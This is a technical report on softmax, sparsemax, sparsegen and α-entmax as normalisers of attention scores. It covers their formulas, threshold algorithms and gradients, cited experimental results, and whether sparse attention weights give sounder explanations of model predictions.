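# Softmax, sparsemax and entmax as normalisers of attention scores, and their effect on sparsity and explanation

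## From attention scores to attention weights, and what softmax does

Attention lets a neural network combine information from different parts of an input in unequal shares. For each part, usually a word or a piece of a word, the network computes an attention score, which measures how well that part matches the information needed. A normaliser then turns the scores into attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. The standard normaliser, softmax, gives every part some weight, however small. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) proposed sparsemax, which can give a part a weight of exactly zero. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019) placed both functions in a single family, α-entmax. The choice of normaliser affects accuracy and speed. It also matters for the common practice of reading the weights as an explanation of a model's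 prediction. Researchers disagree about whether that practice is sound and whether zero weights make it sounder.

### Query, scores and context vector

Attention comes from machine translation. Early neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and generated the translation from it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, and built a system that goes back to the source sentence for each word it produces.

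Their encoder reads the sentence in both directions and outputs one vector per word, the hidden state hⱼ. Because it reads from both ends, each hidden state carries information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around position j. When the decoder is about to produce a word, its own current state serves as the query. A small network compares the query with each hidden state and returns a score zⱼ, and softmax turns the scores into weights pⱼ. The weighted average

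c = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₖhₖ

is the context vector, which the decoder uses to predict the next word. For the word after that the query has changed, so the network computes new scores, new weights and a new average. Every step is differentiable, so ordinary training adjusts the scoring network along with everything else, and nobody has to label which source word goes with which translated word. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75.

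Text classifiers need only a small change to this design. Martins and Astudillo used one that predicts whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The last hidden state of the second sentence acts as the query, each word of the first sentence gets a score, and the model uses the context vector to classify the pair. Such a model produces one list of weights per prediction, which makes it easy to study.

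Transformers, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced and most current language models use, have far more lists of weights, because every position has its own query in each of several parallel attention heads in every layer. The score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector (one per position), divided by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each of those vectors. The network then uses the weights to average value vectors, which it computes from the hidden states. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), each list of weights in a model that generates text from left to right shows which tokens a position reads from, up to and including the current one.

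Every normaliser maps a list of K scores to a point on the probability simplex, the set of all lists of K non-negative numbers that sum to one. With two positions the simplex is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle whose corners each put all the weight on a single position. The support of a point is the set of positions with weight above zero. A point inside the triangle has full support, while a point on an edge has at least one weight of exactly zero.

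Because the weights look like shares of credit, people highlight the words with the most weight and treat them as the reason for the prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives the example of a question-answering model that puts its largest weight on "garden" in "John travelled to the garden", which could suggest that this word was crucial. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged that inference in *Attention is not Explanation*, and much of the later work on faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects what produced the prediction) responds to them.

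### The softmax formula

For a list of scores z, softmax gives position i the weight

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)).

This report uses the scores z = (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, −1.0) as an example for softmax and the other normalisers. Their exponentials are about 7.389, 4.482, 1.649 and 0.368, which add up to 13.887. Dividing each exponential by this total gives softmax weights of about 0.532, 0.323, 0.119 and 0.026.

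The denominator is the same for every position, so it cancels when one weight is divided by another:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ).

The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. The first position's score is 0.5 higher than the second's, so its weight is exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 times as large, whatever the other two scores are. Its score is 3.0 higher than the fourth's, so its weight is about 20 times as large. Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the weights unchanged. The scores (3.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.0) produce the same four weights as the original list, so a negative score, such as the last one in that list, means only that the word scored lower than the others, not that there is evidence against it.

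### Temperature

Dividing all scores by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax changes the ratio to exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T). A low temperature stretches the differences and concentrates the weights, and a high one evens them out. For the example scores:

| Temperature | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.404 | 0.315 | 0.191 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.323 | 0.119 | 0.026 |
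| 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

All four weights approach 0.25 as T grows without limit, and they approach (1, 0, 0, 0) as T approaches zero. The second limit, which *From Sparse Modeling to Sparse Communication in NLP* (Martins, 2021) writes as argmax, gives all the weight to the top score. Argmax produces zeros, but it is discontinuous because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can move the entire weight from one position to the other, which makes it a poor component for a network that learns by small steps.

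The division by √dₖ in a transformer acts as a fixed temperature. If the coordinates of queries and keys have a variance of about one, their dot product has a variance of about dₖ, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. With 64-dimensional vectors, a typical unscaled score would then be around 8 in magnitude, and gaps that large put nearly all the weight on one position. Training can still sharpen the weights after scaling, because larger queries and keys produce larger scores, but the scores have to differ by almost 14 for one weight to fall to a millionth of another.

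### The Jacobian: how weights respond to scores

Training needs to know how each weight changes when each score changes. The table of these derivatives is the Jacobian, and for softmax it has a compact form:

J = Diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where Diag(p) is a square matrix with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ holds the products of all pairs of weights. Raising score i by a small amount therefore raises weight i at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers each other weight j at the rate pᵢpⱼ.

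In the example, the first weight changes with its own score at a rate of 0.532 × 0.468 ≈ 0.249, so raising that score by 0.1 increases the weight by about 0.025. The other positions lose weight in proportion to their own weights: about 0.017 for the second, 0.006 for the third and 0.001 for the fourth. The gains and losses cancel because every row of the Jacobian sums to zero, so the total weight stays the same.

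During training, the Jacobian also carries the error signal from the weights back to the scores. Let vⱼ be the rate at which the training loss (the error that training reduces) changes with weight j, and let v̄ be the average of these rates, weighted by p. Score j then receives the signal pⱼ(vⱼ − v̄). A position with a small weight gets a small but generally nonzero signal, so the fourth position, at 0.026, can still gain weight if its word turns out to be useful. When one weight is close to one, every entry of the Jacobian is close to zero and learning through the scores nearly stops. *Attention Is All You Need* gives the suspicion that this happens as its reason for scaling the dot products.

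Softmax also limits how fast the weights can change. If the scores move by some distance, the weights move by at most half that distance, and no position drops out abruptly. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives this bound by rewriting the response in any direction of unit length as a variance under the weights p, which cannot exceed one half. The response is steepest when two positions hold half the weight each. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) extends the constant to all the ℓp norms, the usual ways of measuring the length of a vector. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) had given a bound twice as large at temperature 1.

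### Why no finite score yields zero

Softmax gives every finite score a weight above zero, because the exponential of a finite number is positive and the denominator is finite. Peters and colleagues point out that a softmax network can therefore never fully rule out an unimportant word. Softmax is also the solution of an optimisation problem with an entropy term that favours spread-out weights, and the entmax family builds on this formulation.

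Softmax attention can produce exact zeros for two reasons, neither of which depends on a word's relevance. Left-to-right language models set the scores of future positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions zero weight. Rounding can also produce zeros, because in 32-bit arithmetic the exponential of anything below roughly −104 is rounded to zero. Apart from these cases, every hidden state enters the context vector. In the example, the fourth word supplies 2.6% of it. That is easy to ignore with four words, but with thousands, many tiny weights can add up to a large share.

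### Cutting off small weights after training

An obvious remedy is to set every softmax weight below a cut-off to zero. Martins and Astudillo describe this as common practice where people want sparse probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.2, only the first two positions in the example remain, with a combined weight of 0.855. Rescaling them to sum to one gives (0.622, 0.378, 0, 0).

Highlighting only the top two words in a display leaves the model unchanged. The other two words still supply 14.5% of the context vector, which the highlighting hides. Removing them inside the model and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 changes the vector passed to the next layer. If δ is the discarded weight, here 0.145, the original context vector equals (1 − δ) times the truncated vector plus δ times the weighted average over the discarded positions. The error is therefore δ times the difference between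 the truncated vector and that average. *SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the error that is proportional to δ. *SpargeAttention2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits the same error into the contribution lost from the dropped positions and the change caused by scaling up the remaining weights.

Discarding small weights after training can matter even when it causes only a small error in one average, because the later layers were trained on context vectors that included all the small contributions. Nothing in training discouraged the network from leaving useful information at positions with little weight. When a normaliser yields zeros during training, the loss already reflects the absence of the excluded positions. If the prediction suffers, training adjusts the scores or the other layers to compensate.

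*AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of replacing softmax in a trained language model with one billion parameters. The softmax model, trained on 50 billion tokens, averaged 53.0 on nine short-text benchmarks. Switching to 1.5-entmax, which is halfway between softmax and sparsemax in the entmax family, lowered the average to 42.2 before any retraining. The average recovered to 52.9 after another billion tokens of training, and to 53.0 after a second billion. This quick recovery suggests that the zeros themselves did little lasting harm, and that most of the loss came from introducing them suddenly. However, the test does not isolate the effect of truncation, because 1.5-entmax also changes the weights that stay above zero.

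Shen and colleagues come closer to pure truncation. They trained a model of similar size with ordinary softmax attention and then restricted each query to 256 positions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, rose from 15.13 to 17.05. A model trained with such a restriction throughout reached 16.54, even though it did worse than the first model when both could use every position. The average score on commonsense questions, which are mostly short, barely changed, from 60.01% to 59.62%. Accuracy at finding a planted fact in a text of about 8,000 tokens fell from 100% to 9.2%. Some of that drop must come from the selection method, which picks whole blocks of text by a rough average score and can miss the block that holds the fact.

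Truncation does not always hurt this much. *BLASST* (2025) reports minimal loss of accuracy from skipping small softmax weights in already trained models, with a threshold that shrinks as the input grows. The size of δ probably explains much of the difference. Discarding very little weight does little harm with or without retraining, but the weight outside the top positions is not always that small. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement in which the top 20% of positions held only 70% of the attention, so keeping only those positions would make δ 0.3.

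Training with the cuts in place can also shrink δ. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a video-generating model this way and found its weights more concentrated afterwards. With the same share of positions removed, the relative error of the attention output fell from 0.49 to 0.41. Hard selection also has a drawback during training, because a position left out receives no error signal through that query at that step. Shen and colleagues think this explains an exception to the general pattern. On the commonsense questions, the model trained with the restriction scored 58.73%, slightly below the softmax model that had the restriction applied only after training.

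## Sparsemax and how it produces exact zeros

Sparsemax makes the cut inside the normaliser, so the network trains with the zeros in place from the first step. Martins and Astudillo define it as a projection:

sparsemax(z) = the point p of the probability simplex that minimises ‖p − z‖²,

where ‖p − z‖² is the sum of the squared differences between weights and scores. Among all lists of non-negative weights that sum to one, sparsemax returns the list that lies closest to the raw scores in ordinary straight-line distance.

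### Why the nearest point often has zeros

One can find the nearest point in two stages. The first allows negative weights and requires only that the list sum to one. Subtracting the same amount from every score gives the closest such list. The example scores (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, −1.0) add up to 3.0, so subtracting 0.5 from each gives (1.5, 1.0, 0.0, −1.5). The last entry is negative, so this list is outside the simplex. The nearest point in the simplex must therefore lie on its boundary, where at least one weight is exactly zero.

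With three positions, sparsemax projects the scores onto a triangle. A point directly above or below the triangle's interior lands inside it, so all three weights are nonzero. Any other point lands on an edge or corner, so at least one weight is exactly zero. The triangle's sides are only √2 long and scores can be any size, so many score lists land on an edge or corner.

### The threshold

Suppose p is the nearest point and positions i and j both have positive weight. Moving a tiny amount ε of weight from j to i changes the squared distance by about

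2ε[(pᵢ − zᵢ) − (pⱼ − zⱼ)].

If the bracket were not zero, moving weight one way or the other would bring p closer to z, and p would not be the nearest point after all. So zᵢ − pᵢ is the same number for every position in the support. This number is the threshold τ, and each position in the support has weight zᵢ − τ. A position with zero weight can gain weight but cannot lose any, so the condition on it is weaker: its score must be at most τ. One formula covers both cases:

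pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ).

The weights must sum to one, and their sum falls as τ rises, so exactly one value of τ works for a given list of scores. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013) prove the same result with Lagrange multipliers in *Projection onto the probability simplex*. They also picture the scores as points on a number line, all shifted by the same distance until those to the right of zero sum to one. The rest are set to zero.

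Finding τ comes down to finding the size of the support, because the support always consists of the highest scores. If it has k members, their scores minus k times τ must equal one, so τ = (sum of the top k scores − 1)/k. The standard algorithm tries each k in turn:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, compute the candidate threshold (sum of the top k scores − 1)/k.
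3. Check whether the k-th score is above the candidate. The support size is the last k for which it is.
4. Subtract that candidate from every score and replace negative results with zero.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang show that once the check in step 3 fails it keeps failing, so the search can stop there. For the example scores:

| k | k-th score | Sum of top k | Candidate threshold | Score above candidate? |
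|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.00 | no |
| 4 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 | no |

The support has two positions, τ is 1.25, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Setting softmax weights below 0.2 to zero and rescaling the rest left the same two positions, but with weights of 0.622 and 0.378, so sparsemax also produces a wider gap between the two nonzero weights.

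### How far behind a position can fall

Sparsemax gives zero weight to any position that scores at least 1 below the top score. The top position's weight is its score minus τ, and no weight can exceed 1, so τ is at most 1 below the top score. Any score at least 1 below the top is therefore at or below τ. For the same reason, a position gets all the weight if and only if its score is at least 1 higher than every other score.

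A position less than 1 behind the top score can still get zero weight, because the threshold τ rises when several high scores are close together. With scores of (2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.2), τ is about 1.57, so the last position gets no weight despite being only 0.8 behind the top score. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) analyse the case where k positions tie for the top score and all others share a lower one. Under sparsemax, the tied positions take all the weight once their lead reaches 1/k, which is 0.5 for two positions and 0.1 for ten.

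It is hard for sparsemax to keep every position. The lowest score passes the check in step 3 only if the gaps between it and all the other scores add up to less than 1. In a 50-word sentence, those gaps must average less than about 0.02. A model in which many words matter at once would therefore need nearly equal scores, and Vasylenko and colleagues worry that a sparse normaliser at a fixed temperature may ignore too many words.

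Sorting the scores adds computation. Martins and Astudillo mentioned algorithms that avoid a full sort and run in time proportional to the number of scores, but conceded that sparsemax seemed less suited to graphics processors than softmax. Newer implementations search for τ directly. The top weight is at most 1 and at least 1/K, so τ must lie between the top score minus 1 and the top score minus 1/K. Gonçalves and colleagues start from this interval and narrow it numerically, without sorting the scores.

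### What sparsemax shares with softmax

Martins and Astudillo prove that sparsemax keeps several properties of softmax. Equal scores get equal weights. A higher score never gets a lower weight, but sparsemax gives zero to every position below the threshold, so their ranking cannot be recovered from the weights. Adding a constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because τ rises by the same constant. As the temperature falls, all the weight moves to the top score.

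Sparsemax reaches that last limit at a finite temperature, while softmax only approaches it. In the example, the top score leads by 0.5, so dividing all scores by a temperature of 0.5 increases the lead to 1, and sparsemax returns (1, 0, 0, 0). Softmax at the same temperature puts about 30% of the weight on the other positions.

The difference between two scores determines the ratio of their weights under softmax, while under sparsemax it equals the difference between their weights, as long as both positions are in the support. In the example, the top two scores differ by 0.5, and so do their sparsemax weights.

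With only two positions, both functions fit on a simple graph. Let the scores be t and 0. Softmax gives the first position the weight 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the S-shaped logistic curve, or sigmoid. Sparsemax gives it

- 0 if t is below −1,
- (t + 1)/2 if t is between −1 and 1,
- 1 if t is above 1.

This "hard sigmoid" replaces the S-shaped curve with three straight pieces. At t = 0.5, softmax gives 0.62 and sparsemax gives 0.75; at t = 1, softmax gives 0.73 and sparsemax has already reached 1. In the middle, sparsemax has a slope of 1/2, twice softmax's 1/4. The general bounds differ by the same factor. A small change in the scores can move the sparsemax weights by up to the size of that change, and the softmax weights by up to half of it.

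### The Jacobian

The derivatives follow from the threshold formula. Let S be the support and |S| the number of positions in it. While the support stays the same, τ equals the sum of the scores in S, minus 1, divided by |S|. Raising one of those scores by a small amount therefore raises τ by 1/|S| of that amount, and changing a score outside S does not move τ at all. Since pᵢ = zᵢ − τ inside the support, the rate at which weight i changes with score j is

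- 1 − 1/|S| if i and j are the same position in the support,
- −1/|S| if they are different positions in the support,
- 0 if either is outside it.

In matrix form this is J = Diag(s) − ssᵀ/|S|, where s is a vector with 1 for each position in the support and 0 elsewhere. The derivative does not exist at scores where a position is just entering or leaving the support, but these scores are rare, and software can use the derivative from either side.

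In the example, the support has two members, so raising the first score by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the first weight and subtracts 0.05 from the second. The other two weights stay at zero. Under softmax, the same change added about 0.025 to the first weight and lowered all three others.

This Jacobian depends only on which weights are nonzero, not on their sizes. It is the same at (0.99, 0.01, 0) as at (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the first weight responds to its own score at a rate of 1/2 in both cases. For softmax, that rate would be 0.25 at an even split between two positions but only about 0.01 when one of them holds 0.99. The sparsemax rate stays at 1/2 until the second weight reaches zero, after which every entry of the Jacobian is zero.

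### Missing gradients and learning

As in the softmax case, let vⱼ be the rate at which the loss changes with weight j, and let v̂ be the unweighted average of these rates over the support. Backpropagating through the sparsemax Jacobian gives score j a gradient of vⱼ − v̂ if position j is in the support and zero otherwise. With the same rates and support, a position in the support therefore gets the same gradient whether its weight is 0.01 or 0.5.

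Suppose the rates in the example are (0.2, −0.4, −1.0, 0), so that extra weight on the third word would reduce the loss most. The signals to the four scores are then:

| Normaliser | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.18 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.004 |
| Sparsemax | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. With softmax, this raises the third score, as it should. With sparsemax, the third word is outside the support, so its score doesn't change, and the score of the second word, the better of the two in the support, rises instead.

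If the scores were free parameters, adjusted individually with plain gradient descent, the third position could never regain a nonzero weight. The gradients inside the support add up to zero, so an update leaves the sum of those scores unchanged. The threshold then stays the same, or rises if a position drops out, so a score below it stays below it.

Dong and Arık (2023), in *SLM*, observed the support shrinking during training in a method for choosing useful columns of a data table. Their model has one trainable number per column and passes these numbers through sparsemax to get a mask. On a dataset with 1,000 examples and 100 columns, they wanted the mask to keep 30 columns, but with ordinary sparsemax the support shrank to well below 10 within 15 passes through the data. According to them, only the numbers inside the support change, so these drift apart until more of them fall below the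 threshold. To prevent this, they multiply all the numbers at each step by a newly computed factor, chosen so that exactly the desired number of columns remains. This kept the support at 30.

Attention should be less prone to such a collapse, because its scores are not free parameters. A scoring network with shared parameters computes them from the words, so an update from one word also shifts the scores of others, and a word that gets no weight in one sentence may get some in the next. The hidden states can also change through other routes in the network. An excluded word can therefore regain weight, but only as a side effect of these other updates. The other members of the entmax family that produce zeros also pass no gradient to the scores of excluded words.

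Positions outside the support receive no gradient, which also saves computation, because the backward pass only has to compute gradients for the positions that the forward pass has identified as the support.

### The 2016 experiment on sentence pairs

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax attention in their sentence-pair classifier for natural language inference. They used SNLI, a collection of 570,000 English sentence pairs labelled by humans. One recurrent network read the first sentence of each pair, called the premise. Another read the second sentence, called the hypothesis, and supplied the query.

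They compared four versions of the system. One had no attention and used the last hidden state of the premise instead of a context vector. Another gave each word an independent weight between 0 and 1, with no requirement that the weights sum to one. The remaining two used softmax and sparsemax. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Attention | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 80.99 |
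| Independent weights | 82.11 | 80.84 |
| Softmax | 82.86 | 82.08 |
| Sparsemax | 82.52 | 82.20 |

Sparsemax's accuracy was 0.12 points higher than softmax's on the test set and 0.34 points lower on the development set. The test set has about 10,000 pairs, so the lead there is roughly a dozen pairs. The result is best read as a tie, and Martins and Astudillo also describe the two as performing similarly, so the zeros did no visible harm to accuracy.

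Martins and Astudillo base their case for interpretability on four sentence pairs from an earlier article on the same task, with the words that received weight in bold. One pair has the premise "Two black dogs are frolicking around the grass together" and the hypothesis "Two dogs swim in the lake". The model classified all four pairs correctly and selected only a few words in each. Martins and Astudillo call those words key to the decision and the selection more interpretable than dense softmax weights.

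This is weak evidence for such a claim. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the article, wrote that the benefit for interpretability was "not very well shown" and asked what softmax would have selected on the same sentences, for example by keeping all words with weights above some cut-off. Two of the three reviewers also asked how sparse the weights usually were. The published description of the experiment still includes no softmax weights for comparison and no average number of selected words. The experiment also did not test whether the selected words drove the predictions.

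The model's design gives reason to doubt this. The network that reads the hypothesis starts from the last hidden state of the premise, so information about a premise word can reach the classifier even if attention gives that word no weight. The version without attention classified 81% of the test pairs correctly, only about one percentage point below the versions with softmax or sparsemax. Much of the information the model used about the premise evidently did not need to pass through the attention weights.

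### Sparsegen: a parameter for the amount of sparsity

One of the ICML reviewers also asked whether the degree of sparsity could be controlled. In 2018 Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, proposed a way to do this. Sparsegen adds a term to the projection and minimises

‖p − z‖² − λ‖p‖²,

where λ is a number below 1 that the user chooses. Among lists that sum to one, ‖p‖² is smallest when all weights are equal and largest when one position has everything. A positive λ therefore favours concentrated weights, and a negative λ favours even ones. (Laha and colleagues also allow a transformation of the scores before the projection; the version without one, which they call sparsegen-lin, is the one that matters here.)

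Expanding the squares shows that this is sparsemax at a different temperature. Up to terms that do not depend on p, the expression equals (1 − λ)‖p − z/(1 − λ)‖², so

sparsegen(z) = sparsemax(z/(1 − λ)).

The temperature is 1 − λ. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary sparsemax, and as λ approaches 1 the temperature approaches zero and the weights become as sparse as possible. One passage in the article states the limits the other way round, but its formula and its experiments agree with the direction given here. For the example scores:

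| λ | Temperature | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 10 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| −3 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even when λ is fixed, the number of zeros depends on the scores. The network can partly offset the choice of λ during training by learning larger or smaller scores.

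Laha and colleagues tried sparsegen as the attention normaliser in translation and summarisation models, choosing λ by accuracy on validation data. From French to English it scored 37.27 BLEU, against 36.73 for sparsemax and 36.38 for softmax. From English to French it scored 35.78, the same as sparsemax and slightly below softmax at 36.00. On Gigaword, a set of news sentences to shorten, it scored 35.90 on ROUGE-1 (a measure of word overlap with human summaries), about one point more than sparsemax or softmax. Some of the gain over plain softmax may come from having an extra setting to tune, since softmax with a tuned temperature also improved a little on all three tasks.

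They also found that a larger λ left fewer source words with nonzero weight for each output word, and they call the resulting attention maps more interpretable for that reason. This reasoning equates interpretability with sparsity. Later researchers tested that assumption by training classifiers at several values of λ and comparing the attention weights with other measures of word influence.

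## The entmax family and 1.5-entmax

Softmax, which exponentiates the scores, and sparsemax, which maps them to the nearest point of the simplex, both solve the same kind of maximisation problem, but with different entropy terms. Peters and colleagues varied that term continuously and obtained α-entmax, a family with softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. Its most used new member, 1.5-entmax, produces exact zeros but excludes fewer positions than sparsemax.

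### One problem, two entropies

Let p·z be the sum of each weight times its score, p₁z₁ + … + pₖzₖ. The weights that maximise p·z on its own put everything on the top score, which is argmax, with its sudden jumps. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, smooth the maximum by adding a term that favours spread-out weights. The problem becomes:

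choose p in the simplex to maximise p·z + H(p),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. It is zero when one position has all the weight and highest when all weights are equal.

With the Shannon entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, the solution is softmax. With the Gini entropy, ½ Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), it is sparsemax. To see the second result, expand the squared distance that sparsemax minimises:

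‖p − z‖² = ‖p‖² − 2p·z + ‖z‖².

The last term does not depend on p, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising p·z − ½‖p‖². Since the weights sum to one, the Gini entropy equals ½ − ½‖p‖², and the constant ½ does not change the solution.

For the example scores (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, −1.0), four candidate lists of weights compare as follows:

| Weights | p·z | Shannon entropy | Total with Shannon | Gini entropy | Total with Gini |
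|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on position 1 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |
| Sparsemax | 1.875 | 0.562 | 2.437 | 0.188 | 2.063 |
| Softmax | 1.581 | 1.050 | 2.631 | 0.299 | 1.880 |
| All equal | 0.750 | 1.386 | 2.136 | 0.375 | 1.125 |

With the softmax weights, p·z is 0.419 lower than with all the weight on the top score. Adding the Shannon entropy of the weights more than makes up the difference. The Gini entropy adds only 0.299, so under that criterion the softmax weights score lower than putting all the weight on the top score.

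Whether a position can get exactly zero weight depends on how fast the entropy grows as that weight rises from zero. The Shannon term grows at the rate −log p − 1, which has no upper limit as p approaches zero. Moving a small enough weight to a position therefore raises the entropy by more than it lowers p·z, however low the position's score. The Gini term grows at the rate ½ − p, which never exceeds ½. If a score is far enough below the others, moving even a tiny weight to it lowers p·z by more than it raises the entropy, so the best weight is exactly zero.

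Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, prove that multiplying the entropy by a temperature T has the same effect as dividing all scores by T. Sparsegen is sparsemax at a temperature of 1 − λ, so changing λ makes the Gini term weaker or stronger.

Niculae and Blondel also used the framework to build other normalisers. Their fusedmax penalises differences between neighbouring weights, so adjacent words tend to get exactly equal weights. They also tried squared p-norms, which gave a smoother sparse function than sparsemax. The squared p-norm family includes sparsemax but not softmax, so it does not interpolate between them.

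### Tsallis entropies and α-entmax

The connecting family comes from physics. Constantino Tsallis proposed it in 1988 for systems that standard statistical mechanics describes poorly, such as matter held together by its own gravity, as da Costa and Modenesi (2026) recount in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*. In the form that Peters and colleagues use, the entropy is

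Hα(p) = Σ (pⱼ − pⱼ^α) / (α(α − 1)).

At α = 2 this is the Gini entropy. At α = 1 the formula gives 0/0, but its limit is the Shannon entropy. As α goes to infinity, the entropy shrinks to zero, leaving only p·z, so argmax is the limit of the family. Tsallis's original definition leaves the overall scale open. Blondel and colleagues chose the factor 1/α so that α = 2 matches sparsemax without a change of temperature.

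α-entmax returns the weights that maximise p·z + Hα(p). Its general formula follows from the argument used for sparsemax. If two positions both have positive weight at the optimum, moving a little weight between them must not improve the total. The score plus the entropy's growth rate must therefore be the same for every position in the support. For α above 1, that growth rate is

1/(α(α − 1)) − pᵢ^(α−1)/(α − 1).

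The first term is the same for all positions, so zᵢ − pᵢ^(α−1)/(α − 1) must be constant across the support. Multiplying by α − 1 and calling the resulting constant τ gives pᵢ^(α−1) = (α − 1)zᵢ − τ. A position whose scaled score (α − 1)zᵢ is at or below τ gets no weight. Together:

pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α−1)).

As before, exactly one value of τ makes the weights sum to one. At α = 2 the exponent is 1 and the formula is the one for sparsemax. At α = 1.5 it becomes

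pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ/2 − τ)².

Softmax is the limit of entmax as α approaches 1. Rewriting (α − 1)zᵢ − τ as 1 + (α − 1)(zᵢ − c), with a suitable constant c, turns the weight into a power that approaches exp(zᵢ − c) in this limit. Physicists call this power a q-exponential, and da Costa and Modenesi identify its cut-off at zero as the source of sparsity. As α approaches 1, the score at which the cut-off occurs moves to minus infinity, so softmax gives no score a weight of exactly zero.

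### Finding the threshold by bisection

For most values of α, no convenient formula for τ exists, but a numerical search finds it quickly. Peters and colleagues take the method from Blondel's *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2018). It starts from an interval that must contain τ. Because the top weight lies between 1/K and 1, as with sparsemax, this interval runs from the top scaled score minus 1 to the top scaled score minus K^(1−α). The search then proceeds as follows:

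1. Take the midpoint of the interval as a trial value of τ and compute the weights.
2. If they sum to less than 1, the trial value is too high, so it becomes the new upper end. Otherwise it becomes the new lower end.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then divide the final weights by their sum.

With α = 1.5, the scaled example scores are (1.0, 0.75, 0.25, −0.5). The interval runs from 1 − 1 = 0 to 1 − 1/√4 = 0.5.

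| Step | Interval | Midpoint | Sum of weights | Trial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.813 | too high |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.172 | too low |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.980 | too high |
| 4 | 0.125 to 0.1875 | 0.1563 | 1.073 | too low |

Each step halves the interval, so 20 steps reduce its width to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The result is approximate, which matters most when a score is very close to the threshold. For instance, stopping after the first step would wrongly exclude the third position. Peters and colleagues note that some inputs need arbitrarily many steps for an exact answer. Gonçalves and colleagues later shortened the search by starting from a coarse histogram of the scores.

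### The exact algorithm for 1.5-entmax

At α = 1.5 the exponent is 2, and τ has an exact formula once the size of the support is known. Suppose the support consists of the top k positions. Their weights must sum to one:

(z₁/2 − τ)² + … + (zₖ/2 − τ)² = 1.

This is a quadratic equation in τ. (For sparsemax the corresponding equation is linear. At α = 4/3 it is cubic, and in general the exponent is not even a whole number.) Let M be the mean of the k halved scores and S the sum of their squared deviations from M. The left side then equals S + k(M − τ)², so

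τ = M − √((1 − S)/k).

The quadratic's other solution, with a plus sign, is invalid because it would put τ above the mean of the scores in the support, and τ has to lie below all of them. If S is greater than 1, the equation has no real solution and the support cannot have k members.

The algorithm of Peters and colleagues sorts the scores, halves them and tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It stops when the candidate τ lies between the k-th halved score and the next one down, so that the top k positions are in and the others are out. For the example:

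| k | M | S | Candidate τ | k-th halved score | Next halved score | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | no |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.031 | 0.179 | 0.75 | 0.25 | no |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.292 | 0.181 | 0.25 | −0.50 | yes |

The first two candidates fail because the next score is above the threshold. With τ ≈ 0.181, the weights are 0.819² ≈ 0.671, 0.569² ≈ 0.324, 0.069² ≈ 0.005 and 0. At k = 4, S would be 1.31, so full support is impossible for these scores. In practice, the algorithm only needs to sort the scores that could belong to the support.

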